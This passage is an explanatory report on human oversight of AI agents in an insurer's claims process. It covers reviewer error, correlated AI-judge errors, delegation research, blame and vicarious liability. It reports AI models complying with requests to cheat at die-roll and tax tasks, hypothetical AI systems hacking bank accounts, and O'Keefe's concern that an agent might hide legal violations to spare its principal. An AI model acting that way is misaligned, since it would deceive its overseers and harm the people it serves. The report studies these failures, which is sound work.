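Reviewers may also try less hard when they know someone else is checking the same work, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether this happens when the other checker is a robot. The researchers asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected, with its findings marked in red. The researchers had scripted these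 marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the session and to omit five defects in the last quarter.

Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students who worked after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. The sample was small, and the difference was only just statistically significant. If this explanation is right, an insurer could not detect the problem by measuring how long the claims manager spends on each file.

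### What extra reviewers add

Companies often respond to a missed error by adding another reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss does not make the next reviewer more likely to miss the same error. If each reviewer catches a share p of errors and all of them are independent, the share that n reviewers miss is:

(1 − p)^n

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or about 39%. Using this rate for p, one reviewer misses 61% of errors, and three independent reviewers together miss about 22%. But if the later reviewers simply rely on the first, the chain still misses 61%, no matter how many sign off. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which each later reviewer independently checks one result in four and accepts the rest.

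| How later reviewers work | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| They check every result afresh | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| They check one result in four afresh | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| They rely on the first reviewer | 61% | 61% | 61% |

This arithmetic illustrates the effect of dependence and does not measure any real chain. It uses a figure for individual programmers on short tasks and treats a handler, a manager and a head of claims as equally good at finding errors. In practice, a head of claims who sees only monthly totals has almost no chance of finding the invoice.

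People can come close to independence in the right conditions. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked participants to find a letter hidden in images that resembled mammograms. People who worked alone found 39.8% of the letters, and from that score the formula predicts about 64% for a pair. Pairs whose members could not see each other's marks found 70.9%. The members of these pairs did somewhat better individually than the people who worked alone, and from their individual scores the formula predicts about 73%.

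A second experiment is evidence against a rule that reviewers must never see the earlier result. This time the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. They spent less time on each image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people who worked alone. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter of the session, the pairs still found 67% of the letters between them. But the marks were again scripted, so the second inspectors never saw what their real partners had found or missed. The experiment shows that people can keep searching after a reliable partner's marks stop appearing, but it doesn't show how much two people who really share their results would miss together.

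Cymek also describes earlier experiments in which people received quality ratings from a highly reliable partner while doing other tasks, and did cut back sharply on checking. Even so, the pairs found more defects than people who worked alone. The claims manager's position is closer to those experiments than to the search for hidden letters, because the handler is usually right, the manager sees the decision before the file, and reviewing refusals is only one part of the job.

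Reviewers who have no contact with each other can also miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose that half of the insurer's silent errors are as hard as the hardest task in *Looks Fine to Me*, where 8% of attempts succeeded, and half are as easy as the easiest, where 75% did. One reviewer would catch 41.5% of the errors on average, so the formula would predict that three reviewers together miss 20%. They would miss about 40%, because all three would usually overlook the hard ones. A chain may benefit more from a reviewer with different knowledge, such as an assessor who can tell a burst pipe from a slow leak, than from another reviewer with the same knowledge.

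AI reviewers have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges, which are models that grade text or other models' answers, on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

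Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors. The insurer could still benefit from having a second AI agent check the orchestrating agent's letters, but it should not give agreement between the two agents the same weight as agreement between two people who read the file independently.

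Extra reviewers add cost and also raise more false alarms. In Cymek's first experiment, pairs wrongly marked an average of 3.0 places across the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people who worked alone. In claims work, a false alarm might send an assessor to a house for a claim that was correctly refused.

None of these studies follows a silent error from an AI agent to a person who approves it and then to a second person who relies on the approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) notes that most experiments on human oversight of AI use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems at work. To test the insurer's chain directly, researchers would have to plant errors in the orchestrating agent's letters, let handlers review them, and pass the handlers' decisions to managers. They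 could show some managers the file first and others the handler's decision first, then count how many wrong refusals each group let through.

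## How delegation changes felt responsibility and blame

Suppose the policyholder complains, and someone at the insurer finds the plumber's invoice in the file. The claims handler says the AI agent wrote the refusal. The claims manager points to the board's deadline, and the head of claims never saw the file. Each of them may sincerely feel that the refusal was mostly someone else's doing.

Delegation can change both how responsible people feel and whom others blame when something goes wrong. Feeling responsible can affect how much care people take beforehand, while blame affects who loses a bonus, a job or a reputation afterwards. The person who feels most responsible may not be the one who gets blamed.

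### Passing on an order

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be increasingly painful electric shocks. In one well-known version, 65% of them obeyed to the end. When somebody else delivered the shocks and the volunteers only watched, the figure was 92.5%, according to Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*

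Being a step removed from the victim only partly explains why people obeyed in Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and found eight factors that influenced obedience. These included indirectness, pressure from a group to disobey, and the distance between the participant and the experimenter.

In 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann used a version of Milgram's obedience experiment to compare people who passed on the order to give a shock with people who carried it out. Those who passed it on obeyed more often. A claims manager who turns a board's deadline into a daily target is in a similar position, because the manager neither set the deadline nor refused anyone's claim.

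Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, looked at how responsible people feel in that position. In their two studies, with 40 and 48 participants, the shocks were real but only mildly painful. Participants earned five cents for each shock their partner received. In some rounds they decided for themselves whether to order a shock, and either a person or a simple robot pressed the button. In other rounds they passed on the experimenter's orders to a person.

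Participants in the two studies rated their responsibility at 81% and 76% when they gave their own orders to a person, but at only 56% in both studies when they passed on someone else's orders. They could still have stopped the shocks when passing on orders, and ten participants in each study sometimes refused to pass on an order to give a shock.

People felt at least as responsible when they gave orders to a robot as when they gave orders to a person. With the robot, they rated their responsibility at 82% in the first study, about the same as with a person, and 86% in the second, clearly higher than with a person. This may be because people can share responsibility with another human but not with a machine that presses buttons. However, participants ordered about as many shocks through the robot as through the person, so feeling more responsible did not make them gentler. People might feel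 more able to share responsibility with an AI agent that chooses its own methods than with this robot.

In experiments from 2018, Caspar and colleagues tested whether responsibility moves up to the person who gives the orders. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns giving orders, delivering shocks and receiving them. They rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely whether to deliver a shock, 41% when they delivered shocks under orders, and 81.5% when they gave the orders.

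An indirect measure gave a less reassuring result. People tend to judge the time between an action and its effect as shorter when the action was voluntary, so researchers treat shorter estimates as a sign that people feel they caused the effect. Participants who delivered shocks estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 under orders. Those giving orders estimated it at 477 milliseconds, almost the same as when they only watched (475). Caspar and colleagues suggest that people who give orders know they should feel responsible, and say they do even if they don't. Time estimates are a rather indirect way to measure a feeling, but the result is a reason not to rely on managers' statements that they take full responsibility.

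In a second experiment, with 33 women, the person in charge sent orders by pressing a key. Her responsibility rating was 90% when the other participant had to follow the order. It fell to 64% when a computer replaced her choice with a random one, and to 42% when the other participant was free to ignore her. If senior managers react the same way, those whose instructions often change on the way down may feel less responsible for the results and have less reason to find out why the instructions change.

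The two experiments gave opposite results on whether people behave worse when they give orders. In the first, participants chose slightly more shocks when ordering them than when delivering them (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In the second, they chose fewer when ordering (31.3 against 36.3). Caspar and colleagues point out that the person receiving the shocks could see who had made each decision in the first experiment but not in the second, so participants in the second who chose to deliver a shock could let the victim think they were following orders. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested. If it is right, a clear record of who decided what could restrain people in a chain even when they do not feel responsible.

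### Giving a machine a goal

People who delegate to an AI agent can often get a result without asking for it openly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested what people do with that opportunity in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their first study, 597 participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

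| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| They chose examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 participants, produced nearly the same rates among those who chose to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how openly people had to request the lie. To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6", whereas turning a dial towards profit left the method to the machine.

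These two studies compared ways of instructing a machine, so they do not show that people are less honest with machines than with human assistants. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and an AI model. They said that about a quarter of their instructions called for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the person and those for the AI model. A fourth study, which used a tax game, found a small difference. On average, participants wanted people to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%.

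Vague goals may therefore be the bigger risk, whether a person or an AI agent receives them. The instruction "Clear these files" lets the handler benefit from wrongful refusals without asking for any, and the board's deadline could do the same for the managers below it. But Köbis and colleagues did not test a profit dial with a human assistant, who might have asked what the setting meant.

Human assistants also refused requests to cheat more often than AI models did. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, reports that when asked to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll task, people complied with 42% of requests and GPT-4 with 93%. In the tax game, people complied with 26% and GPT-4 with 61%. The people who refused gave up a bonus. Replacing a human assistant with an AI model can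 therefore remove someone who might have objected.

The figures for AI models are out of date. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable models. Compliance rates for current models could be higher or lower. The newer models in the study were not better at heeding warnings than GPT-4, which was the oldest of the four and the easiest to dissuade from cheating.

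The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of the user's instruction. General reminders about honesty and fairness worked less well. For the insurer, that suggests telling the orchestrating agent not to refuse a doubtful claim without an assessor's report, instead of telling it to treat customers fairly. Even a specific ban works only if it reaches the AI agent that makes the decision.

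Letting people do the work themselves might also help. In the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, but a handler who has to close 40 files a day may not have that choice.

### Whom observers blame

People can also delegate to avoid blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had participants divide money among a group. A participant could choose a fair or an unfair division, or let someone else choose, and the recipients could punish the others. Delegating shifted punishment to the person who then chose the unfair division. The chance to avoid punishment was also a strong motive for delegating.

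In that experiment, a person made the delegated choice and could lose money for it. An AI agent has nothing to lose, so blame might stay with the human who used it. Two 2026 papers tested how people divide blame in such cases, and their results at first seem to conflict.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was human, and the other was either human or an AI system. The story did not show which member had caused the mistake. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to assign responsibility between the two.

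The human received 7 to 14 points more when paired with an AI system than when paired with another person. The smallest difference (47.8 versus 40.8) came from a study where participants imagined themselves in the team. The effect also appeared when participants judged somebody else, and for both a minor filing error and serious harm.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to participants' belief that the human had more freedom to decide than the AI system. In the study that measured this belief, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. The studies are also limited because all the stories concerned bank loans, the researchers did not register their plans in advance, and participants could not assign responsibility to the bank or the developer.

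Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, included a developer among the parties participants could blame. Participants read about an AI system that hacked accounts at a bank. In some versions, the user ordered the hacking. In others, the user only asked the system to "generate money quickly", and it chose the method. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not force them to blame another less.

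| Story | Blame for user | Blame for AI system | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in story |
| User orders the hacking, and developer had ignored a known danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks only for money | 50 | 74 | Not in story |
| User asks only for money, and developer had not tested properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Adding a careless developer to the story barely changed the blame for a user who had ordered the crime. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average blame fell from 49.7 to 36.4. It fell even though the new story also said that the user had gone shopping and left the AI system unsupervised, which might have been expected to increase blame.

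The evidence for this fall is fairly weak. Carro and Lagnado compared 56 people from one study with 78 from another, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044; the usual threshold is 0.05). But participants also gave the user lower ratings for causing the harm and being able to foresee it, which makes a chance result somewhat less likely.

The papers' findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human colleague with an AI system, while Carro and Lagnado kept the AI system and added a company that had done something wrong. People could blame a claims handler more for working with an AI agent than with a human colleague, but blame the handler less after learning that company A had skipped its safety tests.

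The papers do agree that people judged a human more harshly than an AI system in an equivalent role. Carro and Lagnado wrote another version in which an AI system asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the bank. That human received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI system that had made the same decision.

Describing an AI system as several parts also reduced blame for the user. In Carro and Lagnado's final study, a language model planned the hacking and a separate software tool carried it out. Blame for the user who had asked only for money was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system. This is the closest either paper comes to a chain of AI agents. The result suggests that the handler might look less blameworthy if the complaint report described the orchestrating agent and the document-reading agent separately, even though the handler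 had done the same thing.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Two ideas from the literature on automation lead to opposite expectations about blame. The first is the "responsibility gap", which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict or control what it does, so it may be unfair to hold either responsible. If the public reasons the same way, people will blame nobody.

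In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator shields the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The experiments give little support to the prediction that people will blame nobody. In Carro and Lagnado's most extreme story, the AI system chose both the goal and the method after a user only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign. Participants still gave the user 49 points of blame. Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap. However, Matthias's argument is about whom it is fair to blame, which a survey of whom people blame cannot settle.

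Evidence for the moral crumple zone is mixed. Nyilasy and colleagues' results partly fit it, since people assigned more responsibility to the human without any evidence that the human had caused the mistake. They also assumed the human had more freedom to decide, though a handler with 40 files a day may have very little. But in Carro and Lagnado's story about a careless developer and a user who asked only for money, people blamed the developer more than twice as much as the user.

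Blame may therefore depend largely on what an investigation uncovers. The handler's name is on the refusal letter, while the records of company A's tests are probably at company A. If the insurer looks only at its own file, the handler is the obvious person to blame. Naming one human owner for each AI agent makes it clear whom to ask, but could also encourage the insurer to ask no one else.

Neither paper included a manager, so they cannot show whether people would blame the handler more than the claims manager or the head of claims. Both also measured the opinions of people who read short stories and had no power to punish anyone. Courts work from evidence and legal duties, and have sanctioned lawyers who filed citations that an AI system had invented.

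Even when people are willing to assign blame, they may assign much of it to an AI system, which cannot pay compensation. In the stories where the user asked only for money, the AI system received between 68 and 79 points for blame.

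## Vicarious liability: answering for someone else's wrong

Even if people blame an AI system, a court can order only a person or a company to pay compensation. Vicarious liability is one way to decide who must pay. It makes an employer liable for a worker's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. Courts developed it for human workers, but some lawyers want to extend it to AI agents because these agents now do work that employees used to do.

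### The three elements

A claimant has to prove three things:

- The worker committed a tort, which is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which a court can award compensation.
- The worker was the defendant's employee, or had a relationship with the defendant that was like employment.
- The wrong was closely connected with the work.

The first element, a tort, is easy to overlook because in many cases nobody disputes it. One such tort is negligence, which means breaking a duty to take care and causing harm as a result. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message, the driver has been negligent and the employer can be vicariously liable. The driver is liable too, but claimants usually pursue the employer because it has more money. If the driver was careful and the cyclist swerved into the van, there is no tort and so no vicarious liability.

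Judges traditionally decided the second element by asking who controlled the work. Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains a version of this test. Under it, a legal agent, paid or unpaid, counts as an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the work is done, even if it never does so. English judges came to find the control test too narrow, because hospitals are liable for their surgeons even though a hospital manager cannot tell a surgeon how to operate. They now also consider factors such as whether the worker runs a separate business and bears its risks.

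The classic limit on the third element comes from *Joel v Morison*, an 1834 English case. Morison's driver was supposed to take a horse and cart to Finchley and back, but he made a detour into the City of London to visit a friend and knocked down Joel, who was crossing the street. The judge, Baron Parke, said that an employer is liable if a driver strays from the route while on the employer's business, but not if the driver is "going on a frolic of his own". Morison was liable because his driver had only made a detour.

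An employer cannot escape liability just by forbidding the wrongful act. The London General Omnibus Company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses, but it was still liable when a driver obstructed one and caused a collision, because he was doing his job in a forbidden way. It was not liable when a conductor, whose job was to collect fares, drove the bus. An insurer that bans handlers from refusing doubtful claims without an assessor's report could still be liable if a handler refuses one without a report to meet a daily target.

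An employer is not vicariously liable merely because a job gave an employee the opportunity to do harm. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court considered the case of an employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons who had the job of sending staff records to its outside auditors. He secretly copied the records and published them online in revenge for disciplinary proceedings. The court held that Morrisons was not liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta rather than doing the company's business.

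### Independent contractors and non-delegable duties

Companies do not usually answer for the wrongs of independent contractors, who decide how to do their own work. If a shop hires a roofing firm and a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, the passer-by would normally sue the roofing firm. The shop may be liable for its own fault if it carelessly chose an incompetent firm.

The main exception is a non-delegable duty. The name is misleading, because whoever owes such a duty can let someone else perform it, but they remain liable if that performance fails.

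In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a school pupil had suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court decided that the council could owe her a non-delegable duty, and listed five features of such cases:

- The injured person is vulnerable or dependent on the defendant.
- The defendant already has that person in its care or custody.
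- The injured person has no control over how the defendant performs its duty.
- The defendant has handed over a task that is an integral part of the duty.
- Whoever took on the task performed it negligently.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *New tech, old law part 2* that these duties are rare but can arise in schools, prisons and care homes. They also describe how the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied the idea to AI in its July 2026 statement. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS Trust buys a diagnostic tool from a developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The Trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can then try to recover some of the money from the developer. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks anyone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if they were not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

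That conclusion is hard to square with the fifth feature in *Woodland*, because an AI tool cannot be negligent. A developer's carelessness could satisfy that feature. But if a well-built and well-chosen tool makes a rare mistake, a court would have to relax the fifth feature or find carelessness elsewhere.

The insurer probably owes the policyholder no duty of this kind, since a policyholder is not in its care as a patient or pupil would be. But the insurance contract has a similar effect. The insurer promised to pay valid claims, and it breaks that promise if it refuses one, whichever employee, contractor or AI agent made the mistake.

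### What the doctrine does in a chain of people

Within one company, vicarious liability falls on the employer, not on the managers who supervise the employee at fault. The claims handler, the claims manager and the head of claims all work for the insurer. If the handler commits a tort at work, the insurer is liable as the employer. The two managers instruct the handler but do not employ them, so they are not vicariously liable.

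If the chain runs through several companies, liability usually stops at the worker's own employer, because the companies above it have hired an independent contractor. But the Court of Appeal held in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005) that more than one employer can be vicariously liable for the same act. English lawyers had long assumed that only one could be.

Viasystems hired Thermal Transfer to install air conditioning, and Thermal Transfer subcontracted the ducting to S&P Darwell. CAT Metalwork Services supplied S&P Darwell with fitters and fitters' mates on a labour-only basis. One of the mates, Darren Strang, worked under a fitter named Megson. Horsley, the foreman on site, was a self-employed fitter whom S&P Darwell had engaged to supervise CAT's workers, as Estates Gazette notes in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*.

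Megson sent Strang to fetch some fittings. Strang took a short cut through a section of duct instead of using the crawling boards on the roof. The duct gave way and damaged a sprinkler, which flooded the factory. Thermal Transfer accepted that it was liable to Viasystems under their contract. The dispute was over whether S&P Darwell, CAT or both had to answer for Strang.

Lord Justice May asked who had been entitled, and in theory obliged, to stop Strang from crawling through the duct. Both Megson and Horsley had been, so both companies were vicariously liable. Lord Justice Rix put less weight on control and asked whether Strang was so much a part of both companies' work, business or organisation that it was just for both to answer for him.

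The court split the damages equally between the two companies, according to CMS Law-Now's *Recent Health and Safety cases round-up* (2006). Rix reasoned that an employer that is only vicariously liable has no fault of its own to compare with anyone else's, so two such employers must contribute equally. May thought that dual liability would seldom arise, and was most unlikely where one of the companies was itself at fault.

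If the insurer's claims handler came from a staffing agency, and both the agency and the insurer had the right to stop the handler from approving letters unread, both might be liable under *Viasystems* for the handler's negligence.

A different rule applies when a legal agent appoints a subagent. Suppose the insurer hires an outside claims adjuster, who asks a surveyor to inspect the ruined kitchen floor. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, the adjuster is responsible to the insurer for the surveyor's conduct, and the surveyor is a legal agent of both. The adjuster needs authority to appoint a subagent. Kolt explains that this normally requires a reasonable belief that the insurer consents, or an emergency in which the adjuster cannot reach the insurer and must act to protect the insurer's interests.

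The subagent rule protects the principal at the top of the chain, whereas vicarious liability mainly protects outsiders who are harmed. The subagent rule does not cover an adjuster who gives the inspection photographs to an AI agent instead, because a program cannot be a legal agent "even when serving an intermediary function", as Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law. The adjuster still owes the insurer ordinary care and competence. But unless their contract provides otherwise, the insurer would probably have to show that the adjuster used the AI agent carelessly, not just that its answer was wrong.

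### The argument for including AI agents

The argument for extending vicarious liability to AI agents is that the business using an agent profits from it, controls its work, can pay for the harm it causes, and will take more care if it has to pay. These are familiar reasons for holding employers liable for their workers, but each is less straightforward for AI agents.

An insurer that uses an AI agent to draft letters does profit by saving on wages, and Rix linked vicarious liability to the benefit that an employer gets from its workers. But companies A and B also profit from the same work, so the insurer's profit does not show that it alone should pay. Sometimes the public benefits too. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that reduces accidents for everyone on the road. If the companies behind it had to pay for all the harm but received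 only part of the benefit, they might develop or use too little of a valuable technology. Herbosch suggests spreading some of the cost through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. The concern about underuse is weaker for the insurer, which keeps most of what it saves on claims handling.

Control is the weakest premise, because a company can set an AI agent's goal, limit its access and switch it off, but often cannot predict or explain how the agent will do the work. In that respect the agent looks more like an independent contractor than an employee. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depends on control, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". May's question in *Viasystems* avoids part of this problem because it concerns the right to stop the worker, not how closely anyone was watching. The insurer has that right over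 the orchestrating agent even if nobody exercises it.

According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable for harm from systems that can do more without human input. Such claims are made directly against developers and do not make the user answer for the AI agent.

The ability to pay is a reason to sue a company, but it does not determine which company to sue. A large insurer can pay, but a two-person brokerage using the same product may not be able to. Kolt would look at who could have prevented the harm as well as who has the resources to remedy it. That means considering who had the safety test results and who could change the system's design. Company A may be better placed than the brokerage in all these respects.

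The last premise is about incentives. Suppose, as an invented example, that an insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses 20 claims a year and each refusal costs the policyholder £5,000, for a total of £100,000. One check would cost £30,000 and prevent 12 refusals, saving policyholders £60,000. A second check would cost another £30,000 but save them only £20,000 more. This example leaves aside the insurance contract, under which the insurer would owe the money anyway.

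| Rule | What the insurer does | Yearly cost to insurer | Yearly cost to policyholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Buys neither check | £0 | £100,000 |
| Liability for negligence | Buys the first check, which is enough to count as reasonable care | £30,000 | £40,000 |
| Strict liability, meaning liability without fault | Buys the first check and pays for the remaining harm | £70,000 | £0 |

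The insurer would carry out the same check under negligence and strict liability, but the choice of rule can change whether it uses the AI agent at all. If the agent saves £50,000 a year in wages, the insurer gains £20,000 under negligence liability and loses £20,000 under strict liability. Assuming that human handlers would not have made these errors, strict liability gives the better result, because the checks and the remaining harm together cost more than the agent saves. This illustrates Herbosch's point that a negligence rule may not discourage a company from doing too much of a risky activity.

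The premise therefore supports holding someone liable, but not necessarily the user. Herbosch favours something close to strict liability for developers and a more flexible standard for deployers, because deployers differ greatly in how well they understand the systems they use.

### The missing wrong

Even if all four premises were sound, the first element would still be an obstacle. An employer answers for a tort by its worker, but an AI agent owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot commit the tort of negligence. If a robot had crawled through the duct at the Viasystems factory, S&P Darwell and CAT might both have had the right to stop it, but neither would have had a negligent worker to answer for.

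This is why the Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability for AI tools, according to Mishcon de Reya. Herbosch also calls discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents "misplaced".

Some lawyers have expected courts to be more flexible. *You're Only Liable Twice*, published by Technology's Legal Edge before the Taskforce's final statement, suggests that English courts may treat AI agents like employees, since they already accept relationships "akin to employment". However, the decisions accepting those relationships widened the second element, the relationship between worker and employer, and the workers were still people who could commit torts. A judge could depart from the Taskforce's view, but would need a new answer on the first element as well.

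The objection matters because requiring a wrong by the worker also limits the employer's liability. An employer is vicariously liable only for harm its worker caused by falling below the required standard. If a careful handler refuses a claim because a plumber has forged an invoice convincingly, the handler has committed no tort and the insurer has no vicarious liability. Without that requirement, a company would be liable for any harm its AI agent caused, including harm that no amount of care could have prevented. Anyone who wants to extend the doctrine to AI agents therefore has to propose another limit.

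A court could ask whether the AI agent's conduct would have been negligent if a person had done the same thing. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. This test would work well for the ruined kitchen floor, because a careful human reader would have noticed the plumber's invoice.

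Comparing an AI agent with a human is harder when the agent fails in a way that people do not. Herbosch mentions image-recognition systems that misread a picture after a change of a few pixels that no human can see. A human standard can also be too lenient. Herbosch thinks a doctor may be negligent in using an outdated AI system, even one that outperforms human doctors, if a better system is reasonably available. Courts could compare an AI agent with similar AI agents instead, but Kolt warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard may discourage well-resourced developers from building them.

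One approach treats the AI agent as a tool of the company using it. The agent's act is then the company's own act, and no one needs to find that a separate worker did wrong. This approach is most convincing when the agent communicates for the company. Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* describes a court that attributed a chatbot's answers to the company using it, and notes that liability in England may depend on whether a company presents AI output as its own or encourages people to rely on it.

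But a tool's user is not liable for all the harm it does. If the van's brakes fail despite proper maintenance, its owner has not been negligent. The tool approach therefore helps claimants mainly where the user was careless or where the user's own duty does not depend on fault, as with the insurer's promise to pay valid claims. It does not help a stranger harmed by a careful user's AI agent.

**Imposing strict liability by statute.** A legislature could make companies liable for their AI agents even when no one has committed a wrong. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings. It argues that a gap in liability will open as AI systems replace employees, and that the law should be impartial between technologies.

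A statute is the most secure solution because it does not require a judge to pretend that software owes duties. Its drafters would still have to choose what triggers liability. If any harm were enough, a company would be liable for an AI agent's excusable mistake but not for the same mistake by an employee. To be impartial, the statute would have to impose liability only for acts that would have been torts if a person had done them. This brings back the difficulties of the human comparison, but the legislature could set a separate standard for tasks that no human does.

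The law could also give some AI systems legal personality, so that they could commit torts themselves. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* notes that the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms in England and Wales, has raised this idea in a discussion paper. Legal personality would supply the wrong that vicarious liability requires, but it would mean giving AI systems duties, which is a much larger change than adding one rule about who pays.

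### Alternatives to relying on the doctrine

Kolt and Herbosch both put more weight on companies' own conduct. Kolt uses agency law as a source of ideas and does not argue that it applies directly to AI agents. Section 7.05 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling a legal agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Herbosch starts from ordinary tort law, under which deployers are liable only for negligence, and would raise the standard of care for deployers who know more about an AI agent's limits. Under either approach, a court could examine the company's conduct without having to find that the AI agent did anything wrong.

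Kolt and Herbosch disagree about foreseeability. Negligence normally covers only harm that a reasonable person could foresee, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents because their behaviour is so unpredictable. Herbosch replies to this kind of concern that a defendant need only foresee the type of harm, not exactly how it will happen. Herbosch has the better argument in the insurer's case, because anyone who uses an AI agent to decide claims can foresee that it will refuse some valid ones. Kolt's doubt is more persuasive when an agent has an open-ended goal, such as making a million dollars online, because the user may have little idea what kinds of harm are possible.

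Cullen O'Keefe is concerned with a different question, which is whether liability for users would make the AI agents themselves behave lawfully. Writing in 2022, Cullen O'Keefe, in *Law-Following AI 4*, imagined an AI agent that tries to benefit its principal and therefore takes the principal's possible liability into account. He gave four reasons not to rely on this:

- A capable AI agent might hide a violation instead of avoiding it, since undetected violations cost the principal nothing.
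- Legal scholars disagree about whether vicarious liability applies to AI agents at all.
- A human worker is usually liable alongside the employer, so an AI agent would face fewer legal constraints than a human in the same job.
- An AI agent that can work out whether an act would make its principal liable can already reason about whether the act is lawful, so developers might as well require it to follow the law directly.

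O'Keefe considers the fourth reason decisive. It is a good argument about how to design AI agents, and the first reason strengthens it, because an agent that cares only about expected liability has a motive to conceal the plumber's invoice. But it does not help people who have already been harmed. An AI agent built to follow the law will still make mistakes, and someone has to bear the cost. O'Keefe accepts that further work on vicarious liability may be valuable, since principals need incentives to constrain their AI agents.

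### The insurer, the handler and the claims manager

Under current law, then, whether the insurer is vicariously liable for a wrong refusal depends on what its employees did. The same refusal letter can lead to different answers:

| What happened | Did an employee commit a tort? | Is the insurer vicariously liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The handler approved the letter without opening the file | Possibly, through careless use of the AI agent | Yes, if there was a tort |
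| The handler checked everything available, but a software fault had hidden the invoice | Probably not | Not for the handler's conduct |
| The orchestrating agent sent the letter without human review | Not by approving the letter, though allowing this may have been careless | Not for the AI agent's mistake alone |
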